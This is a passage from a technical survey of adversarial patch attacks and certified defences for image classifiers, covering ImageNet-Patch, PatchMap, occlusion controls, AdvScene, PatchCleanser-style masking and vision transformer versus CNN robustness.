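| Training on distorted images, or changes aimed at common distortions | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% |
| Much more training data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% |

The adversarially trained models, all ResNet-50s, almost never gave the target class, but they still lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy. The ordinary models lost 20 to 28 points. Pintor and colleagues call these drops similar, but the difference suggests that adversarial training against small changes gives some protection here. However, the most accurate of the 15 models on patched images, at 77.4%, came from the group with more training data.

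The patches often raised the target class's score without making it the top prediction. For GoogLeNet, one of the ordinary models, the target class was the top prediction on 9% of patched images but was among the top ten on 48%. For the adversarially trained models, it was among the top ten on only 3% to 5%.

Pintor and colleagues also tried random patches. Accuracy with these was close to a linear function of clean accuracy, so a tester could nearly predict it without running the test. With the optimised patches, the relationship was looser, and the adversarially trained models kept more accuracy than their clean accuracy would suggest.

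### Why transferred patches give only a loose bound

Ready-made patches give an especially loose upper bound on robust accuracy, because nobody optimised them against the model under test. In the detailed results, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both have a clean accuracy of 69.7%. With the patches applied, accuracy fell to 28.9% for ResNet-18, which was used to make the patches, and to 46.9% for GoogLeNet, which was not. Part of this 18-point gap may reflect a real difference in robustness, but the patches clearly also had an advantage against ResNet-18, making it predict the target class on 43% of images, compared with 9% for GoogLeNet.

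A good score may therefore mean only that a model is unlike the three networks used to make the patches. How well patches transfer also varies widely. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches from convolutional networks made transformers miss the person in 40% to over 99% of images, depending on the transformer.

Ready-made patches can't adapt to a defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences for models that locate objects and found that adaptive attacks could often get past them. Pintor and colleagues describe their test as a quick first check and say that attacking the model directly would be more accurate.

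### PatchMap: the same patches in thousands of positions

ImageNet-Patch places its patches at random positions near the centre of the image, and an attacker who can choose the position will do better. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* measured the difference using PatchMap, a dataset of a model's predictions with the ImageNet-Patch patches placed at positions two pixels apart. The model was a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and the patches were unrotated and came in three sizes.

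The full plan covered 50,000 images and ten patches, which would have taken over 10 billion predictions. The first release contains about 110 million predictions, enough for less than 1% of the combinations of image and patch. It tests patch positions thoroughly but includes only a small share of the images.

The table gives success rates among images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly without a patch. In the last column, an attack on an image counts as successful if any position in the sweep caused an error.

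| Patch | Share of image | Random position | Guided by segmentation | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50×50 | 5.0% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Electric guitar", 50×50 | 5.0% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| "Plate", 25×25 | 1.2% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| "Electric guitar", 25×25 | 1.2% | 19% | 22% | 82% |
| "Plate", 10×10 | 0.2% | not reported | not reported | 69% |
| "Electric guitar", 10×10 | 0.2% | not reported | not reported | 71% |

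PatchMap states that a 10×10 patch covers barely 2% of the image. The correct figure is 0.2%, since the patch covers 100 of 50,176 pixels.

The 50×50 "plate" patch has a success rate of 39% when the tester places it at random and 84% when the tester searches for the worst position. The higher figure applies to an attacker who edits image files and can try every position. Someone who sticks a printed patch on an object can't place it to within two pixels in every photograph, so the random figure is closer to that situation.

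Segmentation-guided placement picks a patch position with little computation and no access to the classifier. A separate network estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object rather than the background, and the attacker puts the patch over the area with the highest total probability. Compared with random placement, this raised the success rate of the 50×50 "plate" patch from 39% to 46% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 36% to 39% on an adversarially trained one. Across all five models tested with this patch, the gain was 3 to 7 points, less than the 8-point average that the paper reports. It was also less than half of the gap between random placement and the worst position for the classifier.

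The patches have a lower success rate against the adversarially trained network than against an ordinary ResNet-50, 39% compared with 46%. But Pintor and colleagues measured the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy at only 53.5%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76%. Its robust accuracy is therefore also lower, roughly 33% compared with 41%.

### Separating the attack from mere occlusion

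A patch hides whatever is behind it, so if it covers a bird's head and the classifier then gets the species wrong, the pattern on the patch may have had nothing to do with the error. Testers can check by pasting a plain patch of the same size in the same position and seeing whether the error remains.

PatchMap has no such control, which makes its worst-position figures hard to interpret. Shrinking the "plate" patch from 50×50 to 10×10 cut its area 25-fold, but the share of images fooled fell only from 84% to 69%. A pattern optimised at 50×50 probably loses much of its detail at a fifth of the width. Each image also has more than 10,000 chances to fail, and a grey square might cause an error in at least one position on many of the same images. Segmentation-guided placement has a similar problem, since it is designed to cover the object.

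Pintor and colleagues also tested ImageNet-Patch in print, sticking its ten patches on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon and photographing each combination from three angles, for 90 photographs in total. The three networks used to make the patches predicted the target class in 10% to 34% of photographs, compared with 26% to 61% of images in the digital test. But the accuracy of Inception v3, an ordinary model, fell from 72% to 13%, compared with a fall from 70% to 41% in the digital test. The printed patches may simply have hidden more of the objects, and photographs with a blank sticker would have shown whether they did. With only three objects, a single difficult one can also change a model's score by a third.

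Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, built the control into the score. They studied models that locate a person in an image, but the method works equally well for classifiers. First they paste a grey square and keep only the images that the model still gets right. The conditional attack success rate is the share of these images on which the adversarial patch causes an error. Two invented cases, each with 100 images that the model classifies correctly without a patch, show how this differs from simpler scores:

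| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with the grey square | 20 | 60 |
| Errors with the adversarial patch | 50 | 100 |
| Errors with both | 18 | 60 |
| Ordinary success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Difference between the two patches | 30% | 40% |
| Conditional success rate | 32/80 = 40% | 40/40 = 100% |

The ordinary rate includes errors that a grey square would have caused anyway. Subtracting the grey square's errors overcorrects. In the second case, the adversarial patch broke every image that the grey square had left intact, but subtraction gives a rate of only 40%.

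The conditional rate has its own weakness, because each model is scored on a different set of images. On one of Liang and colleagues' datasets, two models located the person in only 305 and 366 of 999 images with the grey patch. Readers can see how many images the conditional rate is based on if it is reported alongside the accuracies with no patch, the grey patch and the adversarial patch.

Random noise is a useful second control alongside a plain square, because a busy pattern may disrupt a classifier's prediction even if nobody optimised it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used both controls in its physical tests, showing each patch on a screen so that position, size and angle stayed the same. The toaster picture that Brown and colleagues tested is not a control for occlusion, because it shows the target class.

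Occlusion matters less for targeted attacks, because a grey square rarely makes a model predict the target class. The 43% target-class rate on the networks used to make ImageNet-Patch is therefore good evidence that the patterns work. The evidence from the adversarially trained models is much weaker, because they lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy but almost never predicted the target class. Occlusion could account for much of that loss.

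### AdvScene: does a patch survive a change of viewpoint?

A patch on a real object also has to work as the camera moves. Photographing it from every angle and distance is slow, and pasting it digitally onto images can misrepresent how it looks from the side. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tried to combine realism and control by building a 3D model of a real scene from photographs. The model is made of many soft coloured blobs, which a computer can render from new viewpoints.

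The method optimises a patch for one chosen view and attaches it to the object's surface in the 3D model. Attaching it is the difficult part, because a patch that looks right from that view could be floating in front of the object. To prevent this, the method fits a flat plane to the visible surface and keeps the blobs that form the patch close to it. It also penalises any change to the rest of the scene in other views. The patch then stays fixed while the camera moves.

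To check the renders, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects, including traffic signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs per scene, then rendered the 3D model from the same camera positions. The table gives the share of images in which a vision transformer predicted the target class. The flat overlay, the usual shortcut, warps the patch to fit the view and pastes it on.

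| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
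| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The clearest result is for close side views, where the flat overlay predicted success in 60% of images but the real patch almost never worked. AdvScene correctly predicted this failure, and its success rates within 3 metres differed by at most about 5 percentage points from those in the photographs.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency overall, which is 100% minus the 0.7-point difference between the two averages. This overstates the renders' accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overstated attack success by 15 to 17 points, yet the consistency score is still over 82%. Yuan and Zhang accordingly base their main conclusions on near and medium distances. Consistency also does not measure whether the attack succeeds on the same images. It would be 100% if the attack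 worked in one half of the photographs and in the renders of the other half.

They then rendered 59 scenes built around single objects from 2,457 views each, changing one aspect of the camera at a time. Targeted attacks on three classifiers worked best near the view the patch was made for and failed more often as the camera moved away. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at steep angles and unsuitable distances. Patches optimised for that view alone hardly worked anywhere else. Expectation over transformation helped a lot when it covered rotations, shifts and changes of scale and perspective, but very little when it covered only blur and noise.

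Lennon and colleagues had found a similar limit with simulated patches. Success fell steeply once the patch was turned about 60° away from the camera and was close to zero by 70°, even for patches trained on angles up to 60°. Rotation within the image plane was easier to overcome. For the easy target classes, training on all such rotations raised average success from 8% to 81%.

For untargeted attacks, Yuan and Zhang subtract the error rate in the same views without a patch. This removes errors due to a difficult viewpoint but still counts occlusion as part of the attack. A render with a grey patch on the same surface would separate the effect of occlusion from that of the patch's pattern.

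### What a patch result must state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a patch score or repeat the test. The right-hand column gives them for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, one of those tested in ImageNet-Patch.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Image size; size, shape and number of patches, with any limit applied to each image | 224×224 image; one 50×50 square |
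| Allowed positions and rotations, how the tester chose among them, and how many were tried per image | One random placement per patch, up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction, rotated by up to 22.5° |
| Whether each image gets its own patch, and which models the attacker used to make it | Same ten patches for all images; made on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet |
| Optimisation effort: steps, restarts and training images | 5,000 passes over 20 images |
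| Target classes, and what counts as a success | Ten named classes; target class ranked first, over all images |
| Number of test images, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and success rate | 5,000 images; 64.1%, 48.6% and 0.3% |
| Results with a plain or random patch in the same positions | Random patches, plotted for all 127 models; no plain patch |
| Digital or printed; for printed patches, the objects, distances, angles and number of photographs | Digital, plus 90 photographs of three objects at three patch angles |

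## Proving accuracy against every patch of a given size

Testing a patch in thousands of positions still tests only one pattern. A 32×32 patch has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so nobody can try every pattern. A proof can still cover them all, because a patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged. If a defence blanks out an area that contains the whole patch, the result is identical to the original image with the same area blanked out. The classifier must then give both the same answer, whatever the pattern was. The remaining difficulty is that the patch's location is unknown.

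### Choosing masks that cover every patch

*PatchCleanser* solves this with a set of square masks, arranged so that any allowed patch lies entirely inside at least one of them. Suppose the masks are $m$ pixels wide and each starts $s$ pixels after the previous one. The worst-placed patch starts just before the second mask does, at pixel $s-1$ counting from zero. For a patch of width $p$, the first mask covers it only if

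$$m \ge p + s - 1.$$

For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, six mask positions in each direction are enough if the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart, with the last one moved back to fit inside the image. This gives 36 masks, each hiding 8.2% of the image. With fewer masks, each has to be larger and is more likely to hide the object. In one comparison, a fast version of the defence took 79 milliseconds per image and had a certified accuracy of 44.3%, while the version with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds and reached 62.2%.

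### Two rounds of masking

One round of masking is not enough to recover the right label. Most of the masks miss the patch, so the attacker may control most of the answers, and a majority vote could go to the wrong class. The defence therefore checks the dissenting answers in a second round:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the classifier's 36 answers. If they all agree, return that answer.
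2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set in turn, and classify the image again.
3. If a mask's answer stays the same whichever mask is added, return that answer. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

For example, suppose a photograph of a dog is tested with four masks, of which only mask B covers the patch. The first-round answers are "cat" for A, "dog" for B, "cat" for C and "fox" for D. The majority answer is "cat", so B and D are the dissenting masks. Adding B to D hides the patch and changes the answer from "fox" to "dog", so D fails the second round. Mask B already hides the patch, and its answer stays "dog" whichever mask is added, so the defence returns "dog".

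This works for every possible patch if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Let B again be a mask that covers the patch:

- B gives the right answer in the first round, so the 36 answers cannot all agree on a wrong label.
- A dissenting mask with a wrong answer fails the second round, because adding B brings back the right answer.
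- If the right answer is in the minority, B passes the second round, so the defence never falls back on a wrong majority.

The defence therefore cannot return a wrong label. The tester certifies an image using only the clean image and its true label, without running an attack. With 36 masks, the check takes 666 predictions, one for each single mask and one for each of the 36×35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. In ordinary use, a clean image usually needs only the 36 predictions of the first round.

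A safe image can fail the check if a pair of masks happens to hide the object.

### Voting over small regions

Another family of defences classifies many small pieces of the image separately and counts each answer as a vote. A patch can change only the votes of the pieces it touches. If it touches at most $\Delta$ pieces, it can take $\Delta$ votes from the correct class $y$ and give them all to one rival, which closes the gap by $2\Delta$. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, give the resulting condition for a certificate, where $v_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$:

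$$v_y > \max_{i \ne y} v_i + 2\Delta.$$

For example, suppose the pieces are vertical bands 19 pixels wide, one starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the correct class must lead by more than 100 votes. If only two classes receive votes, the correct class needs at least 163 of the 224.

Counting the votes separately for each patch position gives a tighter test. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four pieces of an image vote "panda" and the fifth, on the far right, votes "cat". A patch over the two rightmost pieces leaves "panda" ahead by at least 3 to 2, but a patch over the two leftmost pieces could put "cat" ahead by 3 to 2, so the image gets no certificate.

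Voting lowers accuracy because each vote comes from a small part of the picture. PatchGuard, a 2021 voting defence that also discards suspicious votes, has a clean accuracy of about 55% on ImageNet. However, voting can certify that the correct label stays among a model's top few answers, which is useful for an app that shows several suggestions. Two-round masking can't do this because its proof requires complete agreement on a single label.

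### Certified accuracies compared

Several later papers build on masking. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masking instead of two. *MRCert* also tries to certify images that already contain a patch, and compares its results with PatchCURE, a faster masking defence, and VOT-CrossCert, a voting defence. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) aims only to detect patches. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies two-round masking to German traffic signs. All the figures in the table are for one square patch in any position, and clean accuracy is measured with the defence switched on.

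| Defence | Images | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | What the certificate promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PatchCleanser* | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | Right label |
| Lyu and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | Right label, but the proof is incomplete |
| *MRCert* | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | Right label, with a certificate issued in use |
| *MRCert*, round trip | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 15.6% | The same, even after an attacker adds a patch |
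| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% | Right label |
| VOT-CrossCert (voting) | ImageNet | 2% | 71.4% | 41.2% | Right label |
| PatchGuard (voting) | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | Right label |
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet | 2% | 81.8% | 67.1% | Right label or an alarm |
| Saxena and colleagues, small network, normal training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.8% | 1.7% | Right label |
| The same, mask-aware training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.2% | 53.5% | Right label |
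| Saxena and colleagues, ResNet-50, normal training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% | Right label |
| The same, mask-aware training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% | Right label |

The first row shows that for 62.1% of the test images, no patch of up to 32×32 pixels can make the defended model misclassify the image, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

The 75.5% from Lyu and colleagues is not proven. Six of their masks cover each possible patch position. When the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree, the defence returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if there is none. Their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule picks the right label. If an attacker's pattern produces "cat" on all but one of the images where the patch is still visible, the right label appears seven times. No class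 then appears exactly six times, so the defence returns the most common class, "cat". Such a pattern may be hard to find, but a proof has to rule it out.

The figure is also close to the 74.3% that *PatchCleanser* reports for Minority Reports, an earlier one-round defence that is guaranteed only to raise an alarm. A single round doesn't necessarily save time, either. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, covering each 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42×28 = 1,176 predictions, compared with at most 666 for two rounds with 36 masks.

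Detection is easier to certify than recovery because the defence does not have to work out which answer is right. The certificate from Huang and colleagues still holds if an attacker triggers an alarm every time. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but not if a machine has to act on its own.

*MRCert* has lower figures than *PatchCleanser* partly because its guarantee is stronger. It must hold when a model is in use, where the true label is unavailable and an incoming image may already contain a patch. A test that requires the classifier to give the same answer under every pair of masks as on the unmasked image can't certify a successfully attacked image whose original was certifiable, because covering the patch changes the answer. MRCert therefore uses combinations of three or four masks, and assumes that an incoming image has at most one patch. In a test with real 16×16 patches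 on 500 ImageNet images, it certified 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the classifier, while PatchCURE certified none of them.

### Why traffic signs were hard to certify

A traffic sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle. When Saxena and colleagues tested the smaller, normally trained network on images covered by a single mask, its error rate was about 3% for masks at the border and 50% to 59% for the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike when the digits are hidden.

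Mask-aware training covers each training image with a random pair of the defence's own masks, and half the time one of the two comes from the central part of the grid. The defence and the certification check stay the same, so the guarantee still holds. The gains of 52 and 55 percentage points are far larger than the sampling error on 2,000 test images. But the baseline networks were not trained on partly hidden images, whereas *PatchCleanser* by default trains its classifiers on images with two 128×128 squares blanked out. Some of the gain probably comes from training with hidden regions in general, and a baseline trained with ordinary blanked squares would show how much.

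Saxena and colleagues also attacked each image with a real patch. With the defence, the normally trained ResNet-50 was 74.6% accurate, slightly below its 76.6% without it, and the mask-aware ResNet-50 was 85.7% accurate. These patches were optimised against the undefended classifier at one random position, so they were not the strongest possible attack. On these images, the mask-aware model's true robust accuracy lies between the certified 60.0% and 85.7%.

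### Assumptions about size, shape and number

The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, because it may then stick out of every mask. Assuming too large a patch is safe but lowers certified accuracy. For ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* certifies 46.1% of images against 64×64 patches and 20.5% against 112×112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. Rotating the patch can also break the guarantee, because a 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees spans 45 pixels horizontally and vertically, and masks designed for upright 32-pixel squares may not cover it.

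Allowing more patch shapes also lowers certified accuracy. A patch covering 1% of the image could be a compact square or a thin strip across the whole picture. Six mask shapes, from 5×224 to 224×5 pixels before they are enlarged to allow for the spacing between masks, are enough to cover every such rectangle. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares alone to 49.8% for all rectangles.

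Two separate patches are harder to certify than one patch of the same total area. On the same number of images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two squares each covering 1% of the image and 63.2% for one square covering 2%. The defence needs two masks to remove both patches, so an image is certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, there are 66,711 such combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. A certificate for one or two square patches does not cover the thin, scattered rectangles used by the STROKE attack.

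### Certificates for norm-bounded attacks

Masking cannot remove a change to every pixel, so proofs for norm-bounded attacks have to bound how much a small change can affect the classifier's answer.

Randomised smoothing does this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and returning the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

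$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Changing the image by a length $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the winning probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $r = R$.

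The tester cannot know $p$ exactly, so they estimate a lower limit for it from a sample. The CIFAR-10 tests in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* used $\sigma$ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error. If 9,500 copies receive the same label, the lower limit is 0.943 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.58 = 0.395, less than the usual $\ell_2$ attack budget of 0.5. Even if all 10,000 receive the same label, the radius is about 0.80. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

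Replacing the sampling with an approximation can weaken the proof. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. But it treats the network as locally linear when calculating how noise affects the answers. If this makes $p$ too high, the certified radius may be too large.

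Other networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that if a change of length $r$ to the input can move the list of scores by at most $Lr$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, then the gap between the two highest scores divided by $L\sqrt{2}$ is a certified radius. Computing it takes one prediction and no random sampling. However, the radii are small: *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales such networks to billions of parameters, reports ImageNet results at radii of 36/255 and 1, whereas the usual $\ell_2$ attack budget is 3.0.

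### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, a common method calculates the range of values that each layer can produce when the pixels vary within the budget. If the correct class's lowest possible score is still above every rival's highest, the image is safe. These ranges are usually too wide, so certified training teaches the network to keep them narrow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

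| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained network does better on clean and attacked images, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about its robustness. The "about 0%" comes from only ten images, and the verifier could not certify any of them within 1,000 seconds each. That result is consistent with a true share that could be certified of up to about a quarter. The other network's clean accuracy is 20 points lower, but its proof and attack results differ on less than 1% of images, so its robust accuracy is known almost exactly.

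The highest certified accuracy at this budget in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, a specially designed network. The large CIFAR-10 network whose full AutoAttack run took 23.5 hours kept 71.07% accuracy under that attack at the same budget. Some of this 31-point difference may be due to errors that AutoAttack missed, but much of it reflects how hard it is to prove that a large, accurate network is robust.

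The choice of proof method makes an even larger difference for patches on CIFAR-10. Against squares covering 2.4% of the image, a defence that tracks ranges of values through the network certifies 30.8% of images, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. *PatchCleanser* certifies 89.1%, with a clean accuracy of 98.7%, because masking works with an ordinary classifier and does not require bounds on the values inside it.

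## Comparing convolutional networks and vision transformers

Whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks depends on what the attacker may change. In 2021, several teams found that transformers were more robust to attacks that change every pixel slightly. Other researchers then traced much of that advantage to differences in training, and found that transformers could be much less robust than convolutional networks to attacks that replace one small square of the image.

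### Early comparisons under norm-bounded attacks

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared the original vision transformers (ViTs) with ResNets of similar size. The tests attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual one. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs kept more accuracy, especially under PGD. Among models pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images, the ResNets did better under the one-step attack and the ViTs under PGD.

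The two attacks used the same norm, budget and images, but the more robust model differed between them. The team's explanation is that a ViT's first layer applies one large linear map to each square of the image, which makes it easier to coordinate changes over a wide area using a single gradient. They argue that this disadvantage disappears when PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. However, their PGD was weak because its eight steps, each one eighth of the budget, were just enough to move a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the allowed range.

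In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) used AutoAttack and also found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks, even ConvNeXt, a newer one that borrows several features from transformers. They attribute the difference to convolutional networks' greater reliance on high-frequency patterns, such as rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can easily alter. Among hybrid models, those with more attention layers were more robust. A hybrid called T2T-ViT kept 12.9% accuracy in its smaller version and 20.8% in a version with ten more transformer blocks.

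Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pre-training on larger datasets improved robustness to these attacks, but Shao and colleagues found no significant improvement.

### What remained after matching the training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such comparisons did not separate the effect of a network's design from the effects of its size and training. A common comparison was between a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a ViT with 86 million. The team instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-small, a transformer with 22 million parameters that can be trained on ImageNet alone. After 100 epochs of training, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-small reached 76.8%.

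With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001, Bai and colleagues' more closely matched DeiT-small and ResNet-50 kept 22.1% and 17.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 51.9% and 25.4% for the publicly released versions under the same attack and budget. The transformer's lead was 4.3 points with the matched networks and 26.5 points with the released ones. Most of the difference between these leads probably comes from training, since the standard DeiT recipe runs for 300 epochs and includes several techniques that Bai and colleagues left out.

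A budget of 0.001 is about a sixteenth of 4/255 and a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Saving the attacked image would round the whole change away. At 4/255, both of Bai and colleagues' networks fell to 0%, so they repeated the comparison with adversarial training at that budget:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
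| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-small with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

ReLU and GELU are activation functions, which a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. ReLU, the usual choice in ResNets, turns every negative number into zero, so its slope changes abruptly there. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is a smooth curve of similar shape. Switching the ResNet to GELU removed the transformer's nine-point lead.

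Even then, the two recipes were not identical, because neither network trained well with the other's. ResNet-50 failed to train with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). With the ResNet recipe, DeiT-small lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points under PGD. DeiT-small's own recipe also failed at first, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Introducing the image distortions gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. If the team had stopped at the first attempt, they would have concluded that transformers were far less robust.

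Shao and colleagues instead chose to compare released models that their designers had tuned separately, arguing that a common training recipe may suit one design better than another. This comparison is useful for choosing between finished models, but it cannot show that attention caused any difference in robustness, because the models also differ in training data and recipe.

Bai and colleagues also tested normally trained networks with a patch attack, in which the attacker covers up to 10% of the image with four patches taken from an existing dictionary of textures. DeiT-small kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-small's training included three kinds of image distortion that ResNet-50's did not. One of them, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, which helps prepare a network for patches. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%, and the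 best combination of distortions raised it to 52.4%.

Using the best combination slightly favors the ResNet, because it was tested with eight training recipes and the transformer with only one. When trained with all three distortions, as DeiT-small was, the ResNet kept 48.6%, less than a point above the transformer. Matching the training therefore left the two designs roughly level under both kinds of attack.

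### Replacing one square of the image

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested attacks that control exactly one of the 196 squares that a transformer turns into tokens, or 0.5% of the image. They used ordinary training for ResNet-50, with the same settings as DeiT-small, and the two models reached clean accuracies of 78.8% and 79.9% respectively. They then optimised a separate patch for each image over 10,000 steps, allowing any valid colours.

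For comparison, they also damaged randomly chosen squares with 15 natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified, counting only images that both had classified correctly beforehand.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch on 1 square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial patches on 2 squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |
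| Adversarial patches on 4 squares | 87.2% | 100% |
| Natural corruption of 32 squares | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Natural corruption of 96 squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption of all 196 squares | 49.8% | 38.9% |

A single adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50, but DeiT-small was more robust to natural corruption at every severity level. The smaller models DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 ranked the same way on both tests. DeiT-small was also more vulnerable to targeted attacks, in which one patch made it predict a randomly chosen class on 24.9% of images, compared with 7.4% for ResNet-50.

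Each adversarial figure is an average over 19,600 attacked images, or 196 positions times 100, which suggests that the team attacked about 100 different pictures, each in every position. If so, the standard error for each network could be as large as five points, still far too small to explain a gap of 31 points.

Averaging over patch positions matters more for interpreting the figures. Patches near the centre of the image worked much better than patches near the edge on both ResNets, and on ResNet-18 this held even when the object was in a corner. On DeiT-small, all positions worked about equally well. An attacker who can choose the position therefore gains more against a ResNet, so the gap between the two kinds of model is probably smaller for such an attacker than the averages suggest.

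Aligning the patches with the transformer's grid also helps the attacker. With patches at random positions, which usually overlap two or four squares, the success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Gu and colleagues report that the model was still more vulnerable than the ResNet. The printed stickers discussed earlier would rarely line up with the grid, so 47.9% is the more relevant figure for them.

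### Patch-Fool: an attack designed for transformers

Fu and colleagues used the transformer's own attention weights to decide which square to attack. Each attention layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, called heads. Let $a_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The total attention that square $j$ receives in that layer is

$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h,i} a_{ij}^{(l,h)}.$$

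Patch-Fool attacks the square $p$ with the highest total in the fifth layer. In later layers, each token already contains information from many squares, so the totals are a poorer guide. The attack then changes the colours in that square to raise

$$J = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha \sum_l s_p^{(l)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.002.$$

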